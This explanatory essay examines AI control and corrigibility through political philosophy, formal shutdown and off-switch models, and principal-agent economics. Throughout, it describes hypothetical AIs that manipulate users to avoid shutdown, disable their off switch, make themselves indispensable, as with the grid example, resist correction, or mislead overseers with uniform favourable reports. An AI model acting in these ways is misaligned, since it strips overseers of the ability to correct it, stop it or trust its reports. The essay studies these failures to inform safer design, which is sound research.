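"The AI wants what its overseer wants" can mean two different things. Suppose the overseer wants apples. One AI wants her to have apples. Another wants her to have whatever she wants, and has worked out that this is apples. Both bring her apples. If she later wants oranges instead, the first AI keeps bringing apples, while the second switches to oranges as soon as it learns of the change.

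The fruit example comes from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which uses it to make a slightly different point. Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He intends this *de dicto*, meaning that the AI's aim is "what the operator wants", under that description. If it buys apples because it mistakenly thinks she likes them, it is still aligned, because alignment in his sense concerns its motives and not its knowledge. On a *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to do the particular thing she in fact wants, which is to get oranges. Because his definition ties the AI's aim to the operator's wishes, it allows for changes in those wishes as well as mistakes about them.

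The two AIs contribute differently to the overseer's control. The one that shares her present values has a high q but may have an r of 0. The one that wants whatever she wants has an r limited only by how well it understands her. It will sometimes misunderstand her, and it has to judge when a question is worth interrupting her, but it makes mistakes because it hasn't found out what she wants, and it has a motive to correct them. It passes the counterfactual test whenever it understands her. Researchers have formalized a related requirement as a condition called non-obstruction.

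The difference between an AI that shares the overseer's present values and one that wants whatever she wants is smaller than the fruit example suggests, because people have values about their own future values. Most of us now want our later changes of mind to count. An AI that shared all of the overseer's present values would share that one too, so it might well buy the oranges. It would oppose her only over changes that she would now reject. Suppose that she hates cruelty today but in ten years, without any encouragement from the AI, has come to enjoy it. The first AI will resist her, while the second will help.

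Many people would prefer the first outcome, which means they would prefer good values to control. But the preference looks different when the overseer is a whole society. If people in 1700 had built an AI that permanently held their values, it might still be defending slavery and would regard abolition as the kind of corruption it was supposed to prevent. An AI that wanted whatever people currently wanted would have turned against slavery when they did, but it would also support slavery again if they did. Neither AI would protect people from every bad change of mind, but only the second would let them decide which changes occur.

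Christiano notes that he first called this subject "the AI control problem", following Bostrom, and used "alignment" for building AIs that share human values. He later used "alignment" for building AIs that try to do what their operators want, partly because some people objected to the older name. The word has therefore covered both AIs in the example, so calling an AI "aligned" does not establish whether it would still follow its operators if they changed their minds.

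### The kindly master

Suppose an overseer has an AI that wants whatever she wants and understands her perfectly. Its r is 1. Whatever she wishes happens, and if she had wished the opposite, that would have happened instead. She may still lack something, because this lasts only as long as the AI wants to please her.

Philip Pettit made this point about people in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argued that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do what she likes all her life, but only with his permission, because he could stop her at any time. Pettit concludes that she is not free. In later work he used the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald indulges her in almost everything, though the law of the time lets him forbid whatever he wants.

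Pettit also compares theories of freedom by picturing a choice as a set of doors. On a view he attributes to Hobbes, you are free if the door you want to go through is open. Isaiah Berlin required every door to be open, including those you don't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut them at will. He argues that even a friendly doorkeeper would leave you unfree, because otherwise you could make yourself free by flattering the doorkeeper.

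An AI that merely shares the overseer's present values leaves open the option she wants now, while one that wants whatever she wants leaves all her options open, though she still depends on it to do so. Dowding's revision of Barry applies a similar requirement to power. As Lukes and Haglund report it, an actor's decisiveness varies with what the other actors happen to want, but his power does not, because it depends on how he would fare across all the preferences they might have had. An overseer whose r is 1 only because of the AI's goodwill is decisive, but on Dowding's definition she may have very little power.

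Corrigibility doesn't remove the worry, because an AI's disposition to accept correction could change along with the rest of its character. Even if the AI sincerely intends to accept correction, the overseer still depends on it to do so, just as a slave whose kind master has sincerely promised to free her whenever she asks remains a slave until he frees her.

But control probably does not have to survive every change in the will of the thing controlled. A general controls an army only while the soldiers are willing to obey, and she could not force them to if they all changed their minds at once. If that possibility shows that she does not control them now, then nobody has ever controlled an army, which contradicts the ordinary use of the word. Pettit was writing about freedom, and a person can control something without being free from its power.

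The army also shows why people are comfortable with this kind of dependence. Soldiers seldom all change their minds together. One who refuses an order faces the others, who mostly still obey, and those planning a mutiny have to find each other without getting caught. The general therefore keeps control even if any one soldier changes his mind. An overseer doesn't have this protection if the AI is a single system, because only one will has to change, or if it is a million copies of one system, because whatever changes the mind of one copy may change them all.

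Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, thinks our freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with us. He imagines a giant who is stronger and more intelligent than everyone in the community near his cave. The giant could make himself their tyrant, but he hates the idea and prefers to be alone. Kramer thinks the giant barely reduces their freedom, because he is so unlikely to interfere. This seems right as long as the chance stays tiny. If the giant had a 1% chance of turning tyrant each year, the chance of a peaceful century would be only 37%. A change of heart in a superintelligence could also be permanent. Nobody has measured the probability of such a change, and the AI's good behaviour so far would not reveal it.

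A superintelligence that could overcome every human restraint could not fully satisfy Pettit's demand, however good its motives, because the demand is that the overseer should not have to depend on those motives. A superintelligence that humans could still restrain might satisfy it. Superintelligence is defined by how well a system thinks, and an excellent thinker with no arms, no network connection and a power supply that someone else can cut may have few ways of imposing its will. Whether such restraints would hold is a factual question about the restraints and the people who operate them. They would also make the AI less useful, so there would be steady pressure to relax them.

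Pettit's remedy for powerful rulers is to divide power and give citizens laws, courts and elections through which they can contest what rulers do. The equivalent for AI would be several AIs with different origins, each able to check the others. Thomas Simpson objects that any group strong enough to restrain the powerful is strong enough to dominate everyone else. This objection has some force for citizens, even though millions of them would have to combine, but it is stronger for a handful of AIs that can talk to one another faster than anyone can follow.

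A reasonable demand is weaker than Pettit's. It would require the overseer to keep control through plausible changes in the AI's will, whether from faulty retraining, an intruder's instructions or the AI's own reflection on its goals, and to be able to notice and undo them. People hold generals to roughly this standard. An AI's sincere wish to serve its overseer does not satisfy even this weaker demand, because it concerns what would happen if the AI lost that wish.

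### A mother and her baby

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that people would not be able to keep machines submissive if the machines were much more intelligent than they were. He suggested that developers try to give such machines something like maternal instincts. He cited a mother and her baby as the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

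A baby has some control over its mother. When it cries from hunger at three in the morning, she gets up, and she would otherwise have stayed in bed. She responds just as reliably when it is cold or in pain. But when it wants to put a battery in its mouth, she takes the battery away and doesn't give it back, however much the baby cries. She also has it vaccinated. She acts in the baby's interest as she sees it, so its wishes decide the outcome only when she thinks they are a good guide to what it needs.

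Nobody in the baby's position meets the tracing condition. A baby doesn't know what its mother can do or that anyone might hold it responsible for her, and it didn't give her the instincts that make her get up. In Barry's terms it is very lucky in its mother, though it owes that luck to evolution rather than chance. Hinton's proposal differs because human developers would choose the AI's instincts. If they succeeded, that choice would be an exercise of control, but everyone afterwards would be in the baby's position.

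The mother could also stop caring. Most don't, and Hinton hopes that maternal machines would not want to lose their maternal feelings, just as a loving mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child. That is a reason to expect her care to last, but babies don't rely on it alone. Fathers, grandparents, doctors and judges can step in when a mother neglects her child, because they are as intelligent as she is and don't depend on her. A baby whose mother was the only adult in the world would have no such protection. Other AIs might protect people in this way, if their own care didn't fail at the same time and for the same reason.

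At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if the maternal machines never fail. A good mother makes decisions for a baby because it can't yet make them, and she hands them over as the child grows up, so by eighteen the child can ignore her advice. A superintelligence that kept learning faster than people might never see a reason to hand decisions over. Even if it decided correctly and cared about people, it could still be overruling them fifty years into adulthood.

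## A formal test: what happens if the overseer changes their mind

People who don't want to end up in the baby's position need an AI that lets them correct it even when it thinks they are wrong. Control in this narrower sense is the power to correct, and researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts and assists correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea and listed four things that a corrigible AI does at a minimum:

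- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any new AI it makes must be corrigible too.

An AI that pursues a goal usually has a reason not to do these things, because it is less likely to achieve almost any goal if someone shuts it down or replaces that goal. This is true even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Penalizing deception doesn't remove the reason, because the AI can look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding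 a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

Rewarding the AI for shutting down causes other problems. Suppose it expects 10 points from its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and receives a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. If the reward is 4, the AI loses 6 points when the button is pressed, so it will try to keep people away from it. If the reward is 20, the AI gains from a press, and it might frighten its programmers into pressing the button. A reward of exactly 10 leaves the AI indifferent, so it has no reason to do either. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to make sure that people can shut down the programs it builds. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

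Their criteria describe how an AI should behave towards people who try to correct it. In 2020 Alexander Turner suggested that we want this behaviour because of what it does for the overseer. He called the condition non-obstruction. An AI meets it if switching the AI on leaves the overseer at least as able to get what she wants as leaving it off would, and if this would still be true had she wanted something different. An AI that keeps bringing apples to someone who now wants oranges fails the condition if she could have got oranges without it. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that being corrigible might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive.

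### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023) defined these ideas exactly in *Human Control* and tested Dennis's suggestion. Their running example is a highly competent future chatbot, trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The user may or may not value the conversation. The bot can use what it says to influence whether she asks it to stop, and if she does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

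They call the general form of this situation a shutdown problem. It has five steps:

1. The AI makes a first decision, D<sub>1</sub>, such as whether to manipulate the user.
2. The user makes a request, H, where H = 0 means "shut down".
3. The AI makes a second decision, D<sub>2</sub>, about whether to comply.
4. The AI either shuts down (S = 0) or doesn't.
5. The user gets some utility, U, a number for how good the result is by her own standards, with 0 as a neutral level.

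The third and fourth steps are separate because an AI could decide to comply and still not stop. It might have handed its work to other programs that ignore shutdown requests.

Carey and Everitt then define three properties. An AI is obedient if it is certain to shut down when the user tells it to:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means that we set the user's request to "shut down" ourselves, whether or not the user would ever have made it. A bot so charming that nobody asks it to stop has never disobeyed anyone, but it is obedient only if it would have stopped if a user had asked.

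Vigilance is a property of the user. She is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect a worse result from letting the AI continue than from stopping it:

if E[U | what she knows] < E[U with shutdown | what she knows], then H = 0.

She may ask more often than she needs to. Someone who knew nothing about the AI could be vigilant by always asking. The AI must *ensure* her vigilance, which means it must not do anything that leads her to miss a case where she should ask.

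An AI with both properties could still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Imagine that an AI takes over a country's electricity grid and lets the old manual controls rust. It runs the grid badly, at a utility of −10, but a sudden shutdown would now black out every hospital, at −100. The AI would stop if its overseer asked, and she is perfectly vigilant, so she doesn't ask. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a third property, caution. An AI is cautious if shutting it down would leave the user no worse off than the neutral level:

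E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0.

The grid AI fails because of the −100.

An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that the expected utility of such an AI is never below zero. Stopping is worth at least zero. If the user should expect continuing to be worse than stopping, she asks the AI to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping.

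Shutdown instructability covers most of what Soares and colleagues asked for. An obedient AI has to ensure that a shutdown request still leads to shutdown, and it can't leave disobedient copies running. But the definition covers manipulation only where shutdown is concerned. An AI that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could still qualify, because a vigilant user would want it to continue. The two definitions also treat intention differently. Soares and colleagues say that the AI must not *attempt* to deceive, whereas Carey and Everitt consider only its behavior and the consequences. This makes their version easier to test, since nobody has to know what is going on inside the AI. It also makes control depend on both the AI and the user, because the same bot might leave one user vigilant and lull another.

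### Two chatbots that stop at the right time

Constant supervision is tiring and sometimes impossible, so an overseer might prefer an AI that works out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever a vigilant user would have asked it to, whether or not she asks. If it is also cautious, its expected utility is again never below zero.

The paper compares two ways of building the chatbot. The first, "respect-obey", doesn't manipulate the user and does what she says. Its expected utility is 1/2, for example if a conversation is worth +1 when the user values it and −1 when she doesn't, silence is worth 0, and both kinds of user are equally common. The bot talks to the users who value the conversation and stops for the rest.

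The second bot, "manipulate-invert", manipulates the user so that she fails to ask for shutdown when she ought to, and then does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel out, so the bot shuts down whenever it should. It is therefore shutdown aligned, although it disobeys every instruction it receives.

Suppose the user's values change and she simply wants the bot to obey her. Respect-obey already does that. Manipulate-invert had suited her only while she cared about when the conversation ended and not about who ended it. It still reverses her instructions, so its expected utility falls to −1, whereas shutting it down would give 0. This makes it obstructive under Carey and Everitt's version of the condition, which compares letting the AI run with shutting it down (Turner compared switching it on with leaving it off). Shutdown alignment therefore doesn't imply non-obstruction.

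Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the user's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. Obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction because the AI's response to a shutdown request doesn't depend on what she values. If her values change but she stays vigilant, she asks the AI to stop whenever she should expect to do better without it, and it stops.

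Conversely, suppose the AI would ignore a shutdown request in one situation, however unlikely. Carey and Everitt construct a user who makes the request in exactly that situation, and for whom being ignored is so bad that, on average, she would be better off with the AI shut down. A similar construction works against an AI that lets the user's vigilance lapse. So any gap in obedience or vigilance harms some possible user.

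This largely confirms Dennis's suggestion and gives a formal reason to prefer an AI that follows instructions to one that merely gets things right. But it doesn't show that every gap is serious. An AI that would ignore one request in a billion fails the test, just as manipulate-invert does, because the proof allows users to have any values, including an extreme aversion to one improbable mistake. Actual overseers vary much less.

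The theorem also leaves out caution, so the grid AI passes the test. Its overseer gets −10 with it running and −100 with it shut down. She would also do better with it running if she wanted many other things, since most things people want require electricity. The test compares keeping the AI running with shutting it down now, after it has made itself indispensable. Comparing it with never having switched the AI on, as Turner does, would expose the problem.

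### Why an AI that knows more defers less

Manipulate-invert can safely ignore its user's instructions because it knows what she wants. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned AI that remains uncertain about its user's values will let her stay vigilant and follow her requests, provided that it is cautious, doesn't shut down every time and can reliably bring about its own shutdown. Whenever the user asks for shutdown or is not vigilant, the AI's observations must leave open the possibility that she would prefer shutdown. The AI can then be sure of stopping when it should only if it lets her judge and does as she says. The theorem no longer applies once the AI can learn what she would prefer in some other way.

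*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents an older model of how deference weakens as the AI learns. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a human to let it proceed or press its off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure whether the plan is good for her. If she never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as its other options, because she will stop the plan only if it is bad for her, and in that case the robot wants her to stop it.

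People do make mistakes, and the following illustration shows what difference that makes. Suppose the plan is worth +1 to the human with probability p and −1 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability e whichever it is. By acting at once the AI expects

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If it waits, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so it expects

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

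When p is above one half, waiting is better only if e is below 1 − p. So the AI defers only if she judges the plan correctly more often than it would by assuming the plan is good.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good (p) | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
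| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The overseer in the third column has a 10% error rate in every row. At a confidence of 0.60 the AI does much better by asking her, but at 0.95 it does better by disabling the switch. It has learned more about the plan, so the harm from her errors now outweighs the benefit of asking her. If the AI's confidence is justified, she succeeds more often when it disables the switch, but she loses decisiveness because the result no longer depends on her.

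Sometimes that is the right exchange. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. But the p in the formula is the AI's own estimate. Suppose the AI is 95% confident in plans that are good only half the time. It acts at once, expecting an average payoff of 0.90, but gets 0 on average, whereas waiting would have given 0.40. An off switch is most useful to an overseer when the AI is confidently wrong, which is also when the AI has the least reason to leave the switch alone.

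The pattern does not depend on these simple numbers. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve exactly, the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve and the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait grows with the spread of the curve and shrinks with the product of two quantities, the size of the value the robot expects and the chance that the human overrules its best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants.

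Developers could try to keep the AI less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens a robot's incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful. They also show that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which would be very large for a superintelligence.

An AI may bypass its overseer even when the human makes no mistakes. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives an example in which a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system its code was written for. Code for the new system would crash an old computer, for a payoff of −5, while code for the old system does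 little damage on a new computer. If the AI always asks first, their average payoff is at most 1. If it asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old one without asking, the average rises to 1.75.

Both parties in the example are perfectly rational and want the same thing, yet the best arrangement has the AI acting alone half the time. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it loses nothing by never deferring. Giving the human more information sometimes makes the AI defer less.

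### Fully updated deference

An AI could also decide to become certain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot learns about her wishes only from whether she presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself whether the plan was good.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, develops this into a general objection. In its example, an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that humans know which one. When it starts pursuing the first, its programmers walk towards the shutdown button, and it infers that the second or third goal is right instead. If it shut down, humans would pursue the right goal, whereas the AI could only aim for a compromise between the remaining two. It prefers to shut down if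 that compromise is bad enough.

But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Preventing the AI from learning by observation doesn't solve this problem, because the AI defers only if it believes that human behavior is a good guide to the right goal, and in that case it must also expect to learn the goal by watching them.

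Arbital accepts that this would be harmless if the AI's way of learning were sure to lead it to the right values. Developers could then let it learn as fast as it liked. The objection is that nobody knows how to specify such a method, and an AI with a flawed one would resist correction just as strongly. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know which colour that is, so it has a reason to consult people, but only about the colour. Soares and colleagues had earlier described an AI built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

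Carey and Everitt give a small formal example. An operator prefers one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The AI believes that if it manipulates her, she will report the number after the one she prefers, with 0 following 2. It manipulates her and corrects for the shift, and if its belief is right, its expected utility is a little over 2/3. But if she reports accurately whatever the AI does, the correction makes it choose the wrong option every time, and its expected utility is −2/3. An AI that didn't manipulate her and followed her report would get 2/3 in either case.

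The example raises a problem for an AI that wants whatever its overseer wants. If its method for working out what she wants is faulty, she needs to correct that method, but the AI will use the same method to interpret her correction. An AI that obeys her instruction to stop, rather than treating it only as evidence of what she wants, can stop even if it misunderstands her.

### What the definitions need

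Carey and Everitt propose a way to build a shutdown-instructable AI. The AI pursues any goal its developers like, but may choose only courses of action that are obedient and cautious and that ensure the user's vigilance. However, vigilance and caution both depend on the user's true utility, so the AI would have to know what was good for her to tell whether she was asking for shutdown often enough. Corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes about that utility. As Carey and Everitt note, developers who could write it down could simply build an AI to maximise it.

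Carey and Everitt expect approximations to help. Without a full account of what the user values, developers could, for example, have AIs debate a plan's merits in front of her, or favour actions with small or reversible effects. But the theorem requires vigilance with certainty, and no one has shown that an approximation is close enough. An AI that is indifferent to the shutdown button isn't necessarily vigilance-preserving either. In another of their examples, an AI designed to be indifferent to shutdown manipulates its operator anyway, because manipulation is useful to it for other reasons. As a side effect, the operator sometimes fails to ask for shutdown, and the result is worse than if the AI had been off.

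Some later work tries to avoid relying on the user's utility. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi objects that Carey and Everitt's reliance on it limits practical use, and treats corrigibility as a target that doesn't require specifying human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn any goal into a corrigible version. In training, developers score each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates. The AI gains nothing by blocking an update, because its actions are already scored as if it had rejected the update. In navigation puzzles and in tests on language models that write code, AIs trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came.

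This is real progress on obedience, since the method works without any model of what people value. For the other two properties, *Corrigibility Transformation* relies on the original goal to give the AI reasons to keep people informed and to make shutdown harmless. A developer who can't specify such a goal is not much better off than before. Puzzles and coding tasks also give an AI little opportunity to make itself indispensable.

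The definitions also cover only one yes-or-no instruction. Carey and Everitt defend this choice by arguing that an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. But an overseer who can only stop her AI cannot redirect it, and if she depends on its work, she will often want it to keep working but in a different way. Even "shut down" is harder to define for an AI that runs a power network or has delegated its work to other systems.

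*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes the requirements in other ways. It replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind, and its rule against preventing them applies only in specified circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may depend on the situation. It also drops the rule that an AI must never cause its own shutdown, because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. The toddler's car shows why someone might want a list of circumstances. But somebody has to judge whether those circumstances hold, and if the AI is the judge, it can disobey whenever it concludes that its overseer is in the toddler's position.

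The definition of vigilance has another gap, since whether the user's requests count as vigilant depends on what she knows. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving her or withholding information, but their formula seems to allow some of this. Suppose that nine of an AI's ten projects are worth +1 and the tenth is worth −1, that shutdown is worth 0, and that the AI sends her the same favorable report about each project. Given that report, she should expect +0.8 from any project, so she counts as vigilant even though she never stops one. The AI would obey if she asked it to abandon the bad project, but she can't tell which one that is.

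## Who really decides when the AI knows more

An overseer who can stop any of her AI's projects, but can't tell which one is bad, has a right she can't use well. Economists have studied people in her position for decades, because directors, ministers and investors all depend on someone who knows more than they do. In their models, economists usually treat everyone's preferences as fixed and ask what the right to decide is worth to a person who lacks the information. Control in this sense means effective influence over the decision.

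*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over some of a company's biggest decisions, but top executives may dominate the board that should represent the shareholders. Those executives, in turn, often approve whatever the company's divisions send them.

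### Approving what one can't judge

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and at least one would turn out very badly for each party. If the superior's own investigation succeeds, she picks her favourite project whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate's investigation succeeds, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it because their interests partly coincide, so his favourite is good for her on average, while a project she picked at random might be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority, which he gained without disobeying her or lying.

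The model also gives a value for the right to decide. Let the overseer be the superior and the AI the subordinate. She finds out which project is best for her with probability E, and the AI finds out which one it prefers with probability e. Her favourite is worth B to her, and the AI's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, if she has the right to decide she expects

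EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the AI has that right, she gets her favourite only when she knows what it is and the AI has found nothing, so she expects

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of formal authority:

Ee(1 − α)B.

Suppose she can identify the best project 5% of the time, the AI always finds its favourite, and α is 0.9. The AI then has real authority in 95% of cases, and her right to decide is worth 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 × B, or half a percent of B. It would be worth nothing if she could never identify the best project, or if the AI's favourite were always as good for her as her own.

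Better alignment also gives her less reason to investigate. In the model, the benefit of raising E is proportional to (1 − αe)B. If the AI always finds its favourite, raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that term from 0.1B to 0.01B. She will sensibly check less, so the AI's real authority will grow even though the rules stay the same.

An AI that cared only about its own payoff might also prefer to keep its overseer ignorant. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who can make his superior's investigation easier, for example by telling her which projects are worth investigating. Let β be the fraction of his best payoff that he would get from her favourite project, and let e be the probability that he finds his own favourite. He gains by helping her only if β is greater than e. A subordinate who seldom finds anything benefits from a well-informed superior, because otherwise they may end up doing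 nothing. But an AI that always finds its favourite can't gain from informing its overseer, and it loses unless her favourite is just as good for it.

Formal authority still gives the overseer some power. She approves the AI's proposals only because she expects them to benefit her on average, and she could refuse them all if she stopped expecting that. She could also refuse a proposal until the AI proved it was not harmful, if she could check the proof. Without proof, she may never have reason to use her right to refuse. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, the informed party honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them. The other party takes this advice at face value, so the informed party gets its way regardless of who has formal authority.

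### Advice from someone with a known bias

An overseer who can't investigate could still listen to the AI and correct for its bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why this only partly works. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model to a financial adviser and an investor.

An adviser knows the right amount for an investor to invest, x. The investor knows only that x is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If she invests a, her loss is (a − x)², so she wants a to equal x. The adviser earns commission and would like her to invest a little more, x + b, so his loss is (a − x − b)². Both know b. Sending her a message doesn't itself change his loss, and the message proves nothing about x, which is why economists call this "cheap talk".

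Suppose b is 0.05. If the investor believed exact figures, an adviser who knew that x was 0.40 would report 0.45. If she subtracted 0.05 from every report to correct for this, he would report 0.50. Exact figures therefore can't stay informative, but he can still inform her with vague messages. Suppose he can say only "low", "medium" or "high". When x is 0.40, he would like her to invest 0.45, but he may still say "medium" because "high" would make her invest far more than he wants.

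For such messages to be credible, an adviser on the boundary between two intervals must not care which of the two messages he sends. The investor responds to a message by choosing the midpoint of its interval, so his preferred amount at the boundary has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, this means

xᵢ + b = ½[(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)/2 + (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2],

which simplifies to

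(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider when b is 0.05. Four intervals won't fit, because even if the first had no width, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. Three will, and if the first has width w, then 3w + 0.6 = 1, so w is 2/15 and the widths are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The investor puts in 0.067 when she hears "low", 0.300 for "medium" and 0.733 for "high". At the upper boundary, where x is 0.467, the adviser would like 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733.

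Within an interval of width w, the average squared distance from the midpoint is w²/12, and x falls in that interval with probability w. Her expected loss is the sum of w³/12 over the three intervals:

(0.0024 + 0.0370 + 0.1517)/12 ≈ 0.016.

If she ignored the adviser and always invested 0.5, she would have one interval of width 1 and an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If she let him decide, he would always invest 0.05 too much, and her loss would be 0.05² = 0.0025. Her expected loss when she listens to his advice but makes the decision herself is more than six times that.

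With N intervals, her expected loss from keeping the decision is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. (Ottaviani's draft prints 12N in the first term, but the sum above confirms that it should be 12N².) The formula gives these losses for other values of b:

| Adviser's bias (b) | Messages he can credibly send | Loss if she keeps the decision | Loss if she delegates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
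| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegation is better until b reaches about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the adviser can't tell her anything she could believe, but she still does better letting him decide than deciding alone. Her freedom to correct his advice stops him from giving it precisely. When she gives up that freedom, he uses everything he knows, and her only loss comes from his bias.

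### A reason to hand the decision over

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this does not depend on the particular numbers. A decider does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking it for advice, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large compared with her uncertainty. When the bias b is small, her loss is about b/3 if she keeps the decision and b² if she delegates, so halving the bias halves the first loss and quarters the second.

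Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decider worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent who expects vetoes has a reason to shape proposals to avoid them. This is a concern for anyone who wants a superintelligence to propose plans and a human to approve them.

An overseer could lose control without the AI rebelling. The more closely researchers align the AI with her values, the less she has to lose by delegating to it, so she may reasonably give up formal authority as well as real authority.

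The case for delegating is weaker than these ratios suggest. At a bias of 0.01, the overseer's loss from keeping the decision is 33 times her loss from delegating it, but the difference is only 0.0032. An overseer with another reason to keep the decision, such as doubt that the bias really is 0.01, could do so and lose little. Keeping it may also change what the AI finds out. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert chooses what to learn about his own ideal action and the decider's. If he will make the decision, he learns only about his own. In some cases, having to persuade the decider leads him to learn things that are equally useful to both, and then she does better by keeping the decision.

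She can also delegate within limits. In the investment example, the best arrangement lets the adviser choose any amount up to 1 − b, or 0.95, because his bias is always upwards. This limit reduces her expected loss only from 0.0025 to 0.0023, but a limit helps far more when she is unsure of the bias.

### When the bias is unknown

Suppose the overseer is 90% confident that an AI's bias is 0.05 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1, which would make every choice wrong by the whole width of the scale. Delegating without limits has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.102. Ignoring the AI completely has a lower expected loss, 0.083. If she lets the AI choose only values up to 0.95, the expected loss from delegating falls to 0.031, because even a badly biased AI can't go above that ceiling. But she has to know in which direction the AI might be biased, and be able to enforce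 the limit.

An AI's bias may also depend on the situation, and the AI may be the only one that knows the situation. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) points out that Dessein's result can fail in this case, and reports a laboratory test of one version. A manager and a worker had three possible projects, A, B and C, and only the worker knew which of four possible states of the world they were in. In three of the states, they preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager would earn 120 from A and 10 from C, and the worker would earn the reverse.

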